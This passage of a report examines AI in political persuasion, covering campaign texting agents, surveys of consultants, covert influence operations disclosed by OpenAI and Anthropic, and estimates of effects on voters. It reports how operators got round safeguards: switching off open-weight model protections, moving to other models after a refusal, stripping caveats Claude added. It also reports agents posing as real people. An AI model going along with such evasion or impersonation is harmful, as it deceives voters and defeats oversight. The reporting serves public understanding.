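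Other products make confusion more likely, such as Subtext and aKillion's agent, which answers in the candidate's voice from a "persona" built on the candidate's platform, voting record and approved messages. If nobody tells voters they are talking to AI, this is deceptive even if every answer is accurate. Anchor Change found that 12% of professionals who use AI for material that voters see always disclose it, while 31% do not disclose it or had not decided whether to. These figures cover adverts and emails as well as chatbots, so the rate for live conversations could be quite different. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that a disclaimer makes AI texting "a lot better" but still not ethical, and that AI texting defeats the original purpose of texting voters.

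### Who used it in the 2026 midterms

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in strongly Republican West Virginia, describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local support. He told CBS News that using AI chatbots to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He justified it as another way to make people feel heard by the campaign, which had been its theme from the start.

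Parsi could defend using chatbots more easily than he could have defended other uses of AI. He presented them as a way to hear from people, and nothing he said committed him to using AI in adverts or to liking the AI industry. Candidates who disapprove of AI in general can still adopt one use of it, so a politician's opposition to AI would be a poor guide to whether they will buy a texting agent.

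Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to Daisychain, whose platform holds personalised text conversations with voters, according to the Hindustan Times, which doesn't report how many people replied. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, and by July it had about half that number. All 435 House seats were up for election in 2026, and Justice expected every House and Senate campaign to send texts of some kind, so the campaigns that let a model write the replies were a small minority.

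The publicly named clients don't represent the market. Parsi, Abdul El-Sayed and Defend Our Courts are all Democrats or aligned with them, although Santalucia says Republicans are keener to experiment. Vendors told NPR that most clients avoid publicity, partly to protect what they see as an advantage and partly because nobody knows how the public will react. Wilson told the New York Times that nobody is going to brag about campaigns' use of AI in general, but that it is happening, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*. Public cases therefore probably undercount the use of these agents, and they can't show which party uses them more.

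### Drafting, targeting and live conversation

Most political professionals now use AI, but few use it to talk to voters. The Anchor Change survey asked campaign staff what they use AI for.

| Use | Share of 68 campaign professionals |
|---|---|
| Research | 65% |
| Monitoring the news | 64% |
| Drafting text | 59% |
| Analysing data about voters | 23% |
| Targeting voters | 22% |
| Chatbots or automated replies to voters | 18% |

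Eighteen per cent of the 68 respondents is only about 12 people, and people who volunteer for a newsletter's survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Still, the gap between using AI to draft text and using it to talk to voters is too large to be sampling error.

A larger survey, AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), covers 213 members of the consultants' association, more than half of them owners or partners in their firms. In March 2026, 83% used AI for work at least weekly and 57% daily, up from 59% and 34% a year earlier. When asked for the most valuable ways AI had helped them, 38% chose drafting proposals and internal material and 37% chose summarising large amounts of text. The eight available answers did not include conversation with voters. Only 11% said AI was a core component of the services they sell to clients. The survey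 therefore supports the claim that four in five consultants use AI, but it provides almost no evidence of how many voters have talked with an AI system.

AI-drafted letters can be personal enough to resemble a conversation, though recipients cannot argue with them. Kloiber, a Democrat who ran for Congress in Kentucky in 2026, built an app with a friend from large amounts of his own writing and speech. According to Government Technology, the app wrote letters to tens of thousands of Democratic voters, which carried Kloiber's signature. It tailored each letter to the recipient's work, neighbourhood and voting history and tied it to one of a few bills he planned to file.

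Campaigns also use AI to process what voters tell human canvassers. Volunteers for Swing Left, a progressive group, dictate a summary after talking to voters at their doors, and software analyses hundreds of these recordings to help campaigns adjust their messages. Progressive developers are building an agent that would transcribe the canvasser's memo, tag the issues the voter raised and draft a follow-up text in the candidate's voice for staff to send.

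Translation rarely appears as a separate purchase. It is built into tools such as Convos's agents, which answer in whatever language the voter uses. Neither survey gives a figure for it. A campaign that could never recruit volunteers who speak Hmong or Somali might gain more from translation than from better arguments, but the vendors offer no evidence that voters who speak these languages reply.

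Targeting is harder to define. Defend Our Courts used the simplest form by texting only undecided voters. Republican strategists also test messages on simulated voters, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The company Aaru builds a pool of AI agents meant to resemble the voters of an area, and a campaign can poll the agents or show them an advert. Republicans who have used it told Axios that it models voters well and costs much less than a poll, but they may be biased in favour of a product they bought.

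Campaigns have been slower to use AI for live phone conversations than for texting. In April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were still to come, although Daniels had used Ashley about two years earlier. Regulation may be part of the reason. After a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire residents to skip the 2024 primary, the Federal Communications Commission restricted calls that use AI-generated voices.

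### Campaigns outside the United States

The documented cases abroad mostly involve speeches and images that many people see but can't reply to. *How AI is used to influence global elections* (Ghnaim, 2026) describes how the team of Imran Khan, the imprisoned Pakistani politician, combined old footage with cloned audio to make him appear to give speeches. The team labelled the videos "authorized AI voice", but it isn't clear whether Khan wrote or reviewed the words. In Indonesia's 2024 election, Prabowo Subianto used a cute digital avatar on TikTok and other platforms to soften his image, and won the presidency.

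Ghnaim lists India only among countries where campaigns have used personal data, which is different from having AI talk to voters. The chatbots that argued for candidates in Canada and Poland belonged to researchers, not parties. The Decoder reports that Europe's rules for AI in campaigns are stricter than America's, so European parties may have less room to experiment.

### Why campaigns adopt it

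Vendors sell AI texting partly as a way to fix the problems of ordinary texting. Justice says political texting grew quickly in 2020 as landlines disappeared and people became wary of opening the door to strangers. Campaigns then overused it. A voter in Cleveland told NPR they received up to five political texts a day, and iPhones can now filter such messages out of the main inbox. An agent that answers questions gives people a reason to reply. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, doubts that campaigns should use AI to rescue channels people already hate. If many campaigns adopt these agents, voters will get even more invitations to chat, and the response rate could fall below 1%.

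Cost matters most when people reply. Even a small response rate can bring in thousands of messages within hours, more than a small team of volunteers can answer (Carroll, *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*). Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, expect cheap chatbots to help campaigns with little money. Kloiber's home-made letters fit that prediction, since he trailed his rivals in fundraising, but Abdul El-Sayed's $170,000 bill suggests that a statewide programme is still too expensive for many candidates.

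Fear of falling behind is another motive. In the Anchor Change survey, 74% of respondents thought AI would be essential to staying competitive within one or two election cycles. In the AAPC survey, 56% of consultants also said clients or prospective clients had asked about their use of AI in the past year. But most users of AI texting keep quiet about it, so campaigns learn little from their rivals, and the evidence vendors publish is mostly response counts.

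Kloiber's career shows how weak that evidence can be. He lost his race, then founded a company, Overton Blue, to sell personalised outreach to other campaigns. In *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26*, a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, he presents the race as the experience that showed him the need for his product. Neither his defeat nor Taylor's victory proves whether the letters or texts worked.

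The parties have responded differently to these pressures. In the AAPC survey, 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily, compared with 49% of Democrats. Axios attributes the Democrats' caution to worries about privacy and jobs, and the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Google's Gemini. Wilson adds that disputes over AI's effects on the environment and unions trouble Democrats more. Yet Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* found that 86% of Democrats expect AI to become essential, compared with 65% of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to have a formal AI policy, at 32% compared with 10%.

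Voters may not punish campaigns that use AI deceptively. In three experiments with more than 7,600 Americans, Jungherr and co-authors found that people strongly disapproved of deceptive AI campaigning but did not think less favourably of the party responsible. Instead they became more supportive of strict AI regulation. If this result carries over to conversations, a campaign that discloses its texting agent has even less reason to fear a backlash. Many campaign professionals apparently don't expect it to carry over, since 60% of those in the Anchor Change survey were at least somewhat concerned about a voter backlash.

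## Covert influence operations by states and contractors

An influence operation loses most of its value once people know who is behind it, so its operators don't publish response rates. Most public knowledge of how they use AI comes from the companies whose models they misuse. OpenAI published its first report of this kind in May 2024. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI disrupts threat actors that were using its AI models*, OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to two networks in Russia, one in China, one in Iran, and Stoic, an Israeli firm that manages political campaigns. OpenAI described the trend as "evolution, not revolution", because the operators worked more efficiently with ChatGPT but still struggled to reach real people.

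A social media platform usually notices fake accounts after they start posting, whereas a chatbot's developer can watch operators plan, write and report to their superiors. But the developer can't track the material once it leaves the chatbot or see what operators do with other companies' models. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, chosen because they were notable or novel. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how common these operations are.

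### Which tasks AI has taken over

Operators use AI most visibly to write and translate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. They prompted ChatGPT mainly in Russian and received posts in Russian, English and Spanish. A Kenyan operator had Anthropic's model, Claude, write tweets that sounded like spontaneous comments from citizens, in batches of 50. People working for Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor. When it flagged some claims as unverified, one user told it to remove the caveats.

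Operators also use AI to create fake people who voice these opinions, with profile photos, biographies and bylines for nonexistent reporters. Other software then manages their accounts. Anthropic found that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, had used Claude to build a platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. Its users could set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive, and one request was for a million views in support of the prime minister.

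Much of the operators' other AI use is office work. In 2025 Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write performance reviews for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, who ran a daily propaganda operation through a local radio station, had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting under a neutral name.

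Few operators use AI for the kind of conversation that changed opinions in the trials. The clearest exception in Anthropic's report involves people who worked for media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political front of an exiled opposition movement. They had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. Most campaign chatbots fail because people have little reason to reply to them, but these contacts already knew the activist. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of them changed their views.

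Criminals have gone further than states and contractors in using AI to converse with targets, perhaps because they can measure their results in money. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating agency and talked to Indonesian men who had clicked on adverts. It then passed them to a mixture of automated replies and human staff, who also used ChatGPT. The scammers' messages suggest that they handled hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

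### What still needs people

People still decide what an operation is for. The Kenyan operator had chosen the topics, talking points and hashtags before asking Claude for anything.

People running influence operations also have to find an audience for AI-written text. In the Rybar case, one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the number of followers. The tweets also differed in wording, so this was not a controlled experiment, but follower count is a much more plausible explanation than wording. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state broadcasters distributed the material.

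Some operations still employ many people. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 people in a single province worked on these operations. Another report listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

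Much of this work was meant to silence people rather than persuade them. The user described false complaints designed to get dissidents' accounts suspended, a fake obituary for a living critic, and operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about public statements. Some targets reportedly posted less or gave up, a harm that view counts would not measure. OpenAI matched parts of the user's account to online activity but could not confirm all of it.

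### Rating an operation's reach

Both companies rate operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI to investigate influence operations.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Examples from 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | Malaysian platform |
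| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other public figures | Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call to violence | None |

The categories describe where material spreads, which may have little to do with how many people see it. Rybar's accounts had large followings, but OpenAI placed the Rybar operation at the top of Category Three because it saw no mainstream news outlet pick up the content. It gave a higher rating, low Category Four, to a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. That campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news sites had published its articles.

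An operator can also reach a high category by controlling the outlet. The station in the Central African Republic was part of mainstream local radio, but the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded it in 2017. Its daily broadcasts reached real listeners, but they are weak evidence that the propaganda had persuaded independent journalists.

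Ratings can also be based on false information. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that it had placed another operation in Category Three largely because of the operation's "information partnerships" with British websites. Later research, including work by the French agency VIGINUM, found that these partnerships were probably fictional.

### Reaching newspapers and politicians

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed Dark Clark, the first operation it had placed in Category Five. OpenAI named it after Mia Clark, an invented person through whom Russian operators ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a platform for research on India's relations with Latin America, according to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026). Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* reports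 that the operators paid local researchers to interview experts and write original work, and that the centre published more than 60 articles. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that, on the available evidence, the researchers did not know they were working for Russians.

The best-documented political response followed a much simpler trick. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian newspaper reported on one of the events, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded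 by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

The same group spread false audio recordings in Ecuador and Bolivia. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned of a possible cut in supply and a state of emergency, according to Главком's Ukrainian report *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*. OpenAI matched some, but not all, of the operators' claims to news stories, fact-checks and official denials.

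Dark Clark shows how far a Russian operation can reach, but it provides little evidence about AI's persuasive power. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work, and other parts, such as forging emails to schools, don't require a language model. OpenAI compared the operation's methods to those used before generative AI.

AI probably mattered more in an Iranian campaign that OpenAI disclosed on the same day. Its operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries. They gave ChatGPT drafts in English, had it edit them to suit particular publications, and used it to write emails offering the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson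 University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. However, the outlets were small to medium-sized, and some did not require an editor's approval. One of the personas published on Daily Kos, an American progressive site where anyone can post in the community section without prior review by staff.

The same campaign's social media comments mostly received single- or double-digit numbers of views, likes and replies. OpenAI placed the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. Placing articles in existing publications gave the operators readers they could not attract themselves.

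An institution can also borrow credibility without publishing anything new. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel and promoted a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some attributed to the wrong author. The institute listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as affiliates, but the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that none of them had heard of it. The operation used ChatGPT only to write posts and comments, mostly to promote the site, and these led OpenAI to the rest of the operation. Its Telegram channels typically had 10,000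 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

### Why operators exaggerate

Internal reports give investigators unusual detail, but they may exaggerate because their writers want to impress a boss or a client. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in their target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. The Iranian operators calculated their impact on social media in a misleading way. In the Malaysian case, the platform's own dashboard showed millions of likes and views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures.

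A client who buys a covert influence campaign can hardly ask an outside auditor to check the results, and the contractor may control the accounts that like the campaign's posts. A growing market would therefore be poor evidence that such campaigns work.

Low engagement isn't firm evidence that an operation failed. Anthropic closed some accounts before the operators could build an audience, so its cases probably understate what those operations would have achieved if left alone. The companies may also catch careless operators more easily than skilled ones. One Iranian user, for example, repeatedly named his institution and role in conversation. Public agencies are now less able to check the companies' claims. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have cut the offices that exchanged information about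 foreign operations with private companies.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

In 2026 some operators also began to let AI run their accounts. According to The Indian Express, US officials and security researchers told reporters about campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The operators used Chinese open-weight models and in most cases had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts.

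The investigators attributed one campaign to the Iranian state and another to the Chinese state, and traced two more to private companies in Israel. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year. Only one of the Israeli companies, IntelEye of Tel Aviv, has been named. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that its campaign was an experiment to test the safety of AI models and that the company "does not operate influence campaigns".

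The officials spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't easily check the attributions. The follower count is also hard to interpret, since fake accounts often follow one another and real followers may not believe what an account posts. Using agents could still cut costs, because a few people could supervise hundreds of them, whereas the Chinese police reports described hundreds of staff. Platforms could respond by detecting automated behaviour more aggressively, but there is no public evidence yet on how quickly they found these accounts.

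An operator can work almost alone even without such agents. One person in rural Bangladesh used a short program and 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Other software turned the stories into videos and queued them for publication. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms but no evidence that they reached a wider audience and no proof that the party was involved.

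### Influence for hire

According to the 2020 Oxford inventory, private contractors were running campaigns for political actors in 48 countries. AI has since made it easier to enter the business. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that falling costs allow many more firms to offer these services.

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran one of the largest networks Anthropic found. It had about 70 fake news sites, each paired with an X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which suggests that the agency was working for clients rather than for a cause. Anthropic could not identify those clients. Anthropic placed the network in Category Two because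 most of the articles drew little engagement.

For some of these firms, covert political work is an extension of ordinary marketing. The Kenyan operator used the same template to promote retail brands and to praise a cabinet minister. Marketers who already know how to disguise an advert as a customer's comment need to learn very little to disguise a political message as a citizen's, and they may see no great difference between the two. One operator in Anthropic's report was preparing to sell a course on the workflow, which fits Rogers's view that new techniques spread mainly through personal contact.

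The prices of covert influence operations are rarely public. A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, including one with an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. The plans included local agents and large public events as well as social media accounts, which means much of that money would have paid for people. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

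Hiring a contractor also lets a client deny involvement. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign with invented journalists looked like the work of a commercial firm, but could not say which one or who had paid for it.

### Hosted chatbots, open-weight models and official buyers

Companies forbid these uses, but an operator can reach a hosted chatbot through a virtual private network, a foreign phone number or a reseller. When one company bans an operator, others may not know about it. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation only after OpenAI warned it about repeat offenders on ChatGPT.

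A model's refusal may have little effect when operators have an alternative. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports mentioned experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Operators who run such models on their own computers leave no records with a developer, so the published cases contain the least information about this method, which is also the hardest to control.

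Some operators still use hosted chatbots when they could use open models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to make content against American data centres. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* quotes the company calling it "ironic" to attack American AI with American AI. OpenAI has a commercial interest in associating opposition to data centres with China, but it placed this campaign in Category One and said the operators had tried to exploit concerns the public already had.

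The fullest public account of a contractor working with an open-weight model comes from documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose work closely follows the government's interests. According to the documents, GoLaxy used tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model to create personas that adapt their messages to an audience, deployed personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and in defence of Hong Kong's national security law, and held profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. Taiwan voted in January 2024, a year before DeepSeek released that model, so any personas used in the election must have relied on other tools.

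Some governments treat influence operations as an ordinary public duty at home while hiding them abroad. Anthropic banned three accounts run by people working within or for Iranian state propaganda institutions. These users tied their work to an official doctrine that makes producing propaganda a religious and strategic obligation, and one of them used Claude to prepare ministerial plans. Anthropic also linked an account to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's description is inconsistent on whether they delivered it.

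The American military has stated its interest more openly. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”* (Biddle, 2025) describes a document in which US Special Operations Command lists technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list includes a system of AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations". The command wrote that such a program could let it "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". A spokesperson said that the command's online operations comply with US law and do not target the American public, and that Pentagon rules on AI require human oversight and decision-making.

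The document is a wish list and doesn't show that the command bought or used anything. But contractors can learn from it that a large, lawful customer wants the product. A firm that might hesitate to work for an anonymous client could bid openly for such a contract, as British soldiers could openly join the 77th Brigade, even if the resulting accounts hide who runs them. Keeping foreign and domestic audiences apart will also be difficult, because a post aimed at readers abroad can reach Americans on the same platform.

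### Fake accounts in the American debate about AI

Campaigners have also faced accusations of using these methods in the domestic debate over AI. Leading the Future, funded largely by people in the AI industry, is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, to sockpuppets, accounts whose owners pose as someone else.

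One X account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It posted generic jokes until the group began campaigning publicly in October, then turned to mocking critics of AI. It often argued with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic who had started posting about AI on the same day. The timing suggests a link to the group but does not by itself prove that it ran either account. If it ran both, it invented the opponent it ridiculed. The newsletter Obsolete reports that "Jonathan Doomer" posted an image of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on property belonging to OpenAI's chief executive.

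Leading the Future's published reply concerns a different allegation. Johnston, who works for the watchdog group the Midas Project, had earlier reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. The super PAC said that it had not known of the platform or used it, that an outside vendor apparently had, and that it had ended the vendor's work. OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and has given them no money, though its president, Greg Brockman, personally donated $25 million to Leading the Future.

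If the super PAC's account is accurate, its supplier added invented journalists to the campaign without being asked. Political groups that buy services through several layers of agencies may therefore be using AI personas before anyone in charge has decided whether to.

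## From trial results to effects on the public

Campaign vendors count conversations, and covert operators count followers. The trials measure whether people changed their minds, but only among people whom researchers paid to talk. To estimate an effect on the public, we have to combine these counts with the trial results.

### Four numbers to multiply

The simplest estimate is a product:

effect on the public = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

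The texting firm Vector Political sent 3 million texts that led to about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%, according to CBS News. In the expert trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI moved opinion by 12.9 points immediately and by 1.9 points five to ten months later. If the texting conversations had the same effects, the average effect per text would be 0.15 points at first (0.0117 × 12.9) and 0.02 points months later.

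The same sum for other kinds of outreach gives similar results.

| Outreach | Share who converse | Average effect at once (points) | Average effect five to ten months later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector's texts | 1.2% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Texts before the Wisconsin court election | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Online advert that offered $1 for a chat | 0.9% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Vector's most favourable claim (10% reply, and a fifth of them exchange ten or more texts) | 2% | 0.26 | 0.04 |
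| Paid trial | 100% | 12.9 | 1.9 |

These averages rest on several assumptions, most of which make the chatbot look more effective. The 12.9 points are for policy proposals. In the American voter experiment, the better of the two chatbots moved opposing voters by 3.9 points, which would lower the average for Vector's texts to 0.05. The calculation also assumes every conversation is as long as those in the trials, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Some voters talk to Vector's agent "for hours", Vector's partner Marty Santalucia says in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Others may send only one or two replies.

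The estimate also leaves out the 99% who never reply. Some of them read the text, and it may inform or annoy them. If it lowered non-repliers' opinion of the candidate by an average of 0.15 points, that would cancel the whole gain from the conversations. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that each text went to a different person, which may understate the chatbot's effect. If Vector texted each person three times, it reached only a million people, and the average effect per person would be 0.45 points instead of 0.15.

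Effects on votes are harder to estimate than effects on opinions. The American voter experiment changed one vote intention in 25. At that rate, Vector's 35,000 conversations would change about 1,400 vote intentions, or one for every 2,100 texts.

### How much of a trial effect survives outside it

Even people who see a message may respond less than they would in a trial, where researchers tell them to pay attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advert's effect in a survey experiment would remain if people saw the same advert before a YouTube video. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

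Their estimate that a chatbot persuades voters more cheaply than ordinary campaign methods depends heavily on this discount. They applied the lowest answer, 1%, to the video and no discount to the chatbot. In their experiment, the video's effect a month later was about 5 percentage points, so they assumed a real-world effect of 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand viewings, the video would cost $100 per persuaded voter. With the median answer, its effect would be 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot's $48 to $74.

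Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer because field studies usually find that campaigns persuade very few people, and experts tend to overrate how persuasive messages are. But they also found that people who came through the adverts were less willing to engage with the chatbot than the paid participants were, so the chatbot's estimated effect should probably be lowered too.

Their estimate of scale doesn't depend on the video. If their $1 advert reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters, or 0.04% of the people it reached. They say this may be an upper bound, because a university placed the advert and people tend to respond more to universities than to other senders.

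### The sceptical case

Campaigns struggled to persuade people long before chatbots. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews the evidence and argues that observers overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. Candidates and groups spent more than $15 billion on the American elections that year. Yet a study the paper cites, by Kalla and Broockman, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. Their own nine further experiments also averaged zero.

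Some of that contact was personal conversation, so the result is relevant to chatbots as well as adverts. Persuasion could still affect other opinions, since Hackenburg and colleagues point to field experiments in which professional canvassers durably changed people's political attitudes. A sceptic can therefore accept all the trial results on policy proposals and still doubt that chatbots will change the outcome of a presidential race.

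Simon and Altay add that experts had expected AI to have a much larger effect in 2024. In one large survey of AI researchers, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. Simon had published a sceptical forecast in 2023, before the elections, which gives the argument more weight than if it had been made only afterwards. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* also concluded that AI had changed the information landscape less than people had expected, though it warned of smaller harms, such as last-minute fakes that discourage people from voting. The forecasts for 2024 were mostly about deepfakes, misinformation and targeted adverts. Their failure shows that alarm about AI can be premature, but it is weak evidence about chatbots that argue with voters one at a time, which campaigns began to use more widely in 2026.

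*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, makes a more general argument. When factors are multiplied together, doubling any one doubles the result, so the factor that varies most has the most influence. The essay argues that this factor is exposure. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

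The expert trials fit this pattern. Right after the conversation, the AI had moved opinion about 1.8 times as far as the human persuaders had. A campaign with average human persuaders could make up that difference by getting nearly twice as many people to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues accept the argument and cite the essay, so they disagree with their sceptics less than readers of the headlines would think.

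Two weeks after the American midterms, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for signs that AI persuasion had affected the results and found none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts and acknowledged that these had not worked very well. Republicans paid for about 90% of them and lost badly. One texting campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Tadepalli also expected that effective AI messaging would produce a late swing towards the side that used it most, which polls would partly miss. Instead, polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

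The election result is the weakest part of this evidence. An advert with AI-generated images can't answer a voter, so its failure is little evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation. Republicans might also have lost by more without the adverts. Vector's texts could have produced an effect of 0.15 points, and a polling error of four points is more than 25 times as large, so nobody could have found the effect in the results even if it was real. Tadepalli's evidence rules out large effects much better than small ones.

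Tadepalli's evidence on covert operations needs updating. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, rated above Category Two, but the Russian operation Dark Clark has since reached Category Five. AI contributed little to that result, so the case still supports Tadepalli's wider point.

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, weighs the same evidence and puts AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, between that of a median person and a median professional. That is well below what the expert trials suggest, because Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. This reasoning doesn't separate persuasive ability from the number of people reached, since a very persuasive chatbot that hardly anyone talks to would also have little visible effect.

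### When voters start the conversation

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that people already talk to chatbots without a campaign contacting them first. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them to discuss politics. A civic organisation told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate. If that is right, the figure is around 20 times the share of Vector's texts that led to a conversation.

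These chatbots have no instruction to persuade, so their effect per conversation is probably much smaller than in the trials. But if they leaned slightly to one side and moved the people who asked them by an average of one point, the effect across all eligible voters would be 0.25 points, more than the immediate effect of Vector's texts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies in which conversations with general-purpose chatbots shifted people's political views. The effects might partly cancel out if chatbots leaned in different directions, but if several leaned the same way, their developers would have more influence over the vote than any campaign that bought a texting agent.

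A chatbot can also affect a vote by being wrong. Marketplace describes a Scottish election in which a chatbot invented a candidate and gave a voter the wrong constituency for their address. Mistakes like these could lose a candidate votes without persuading anyone, and opinion trials would not detect them.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

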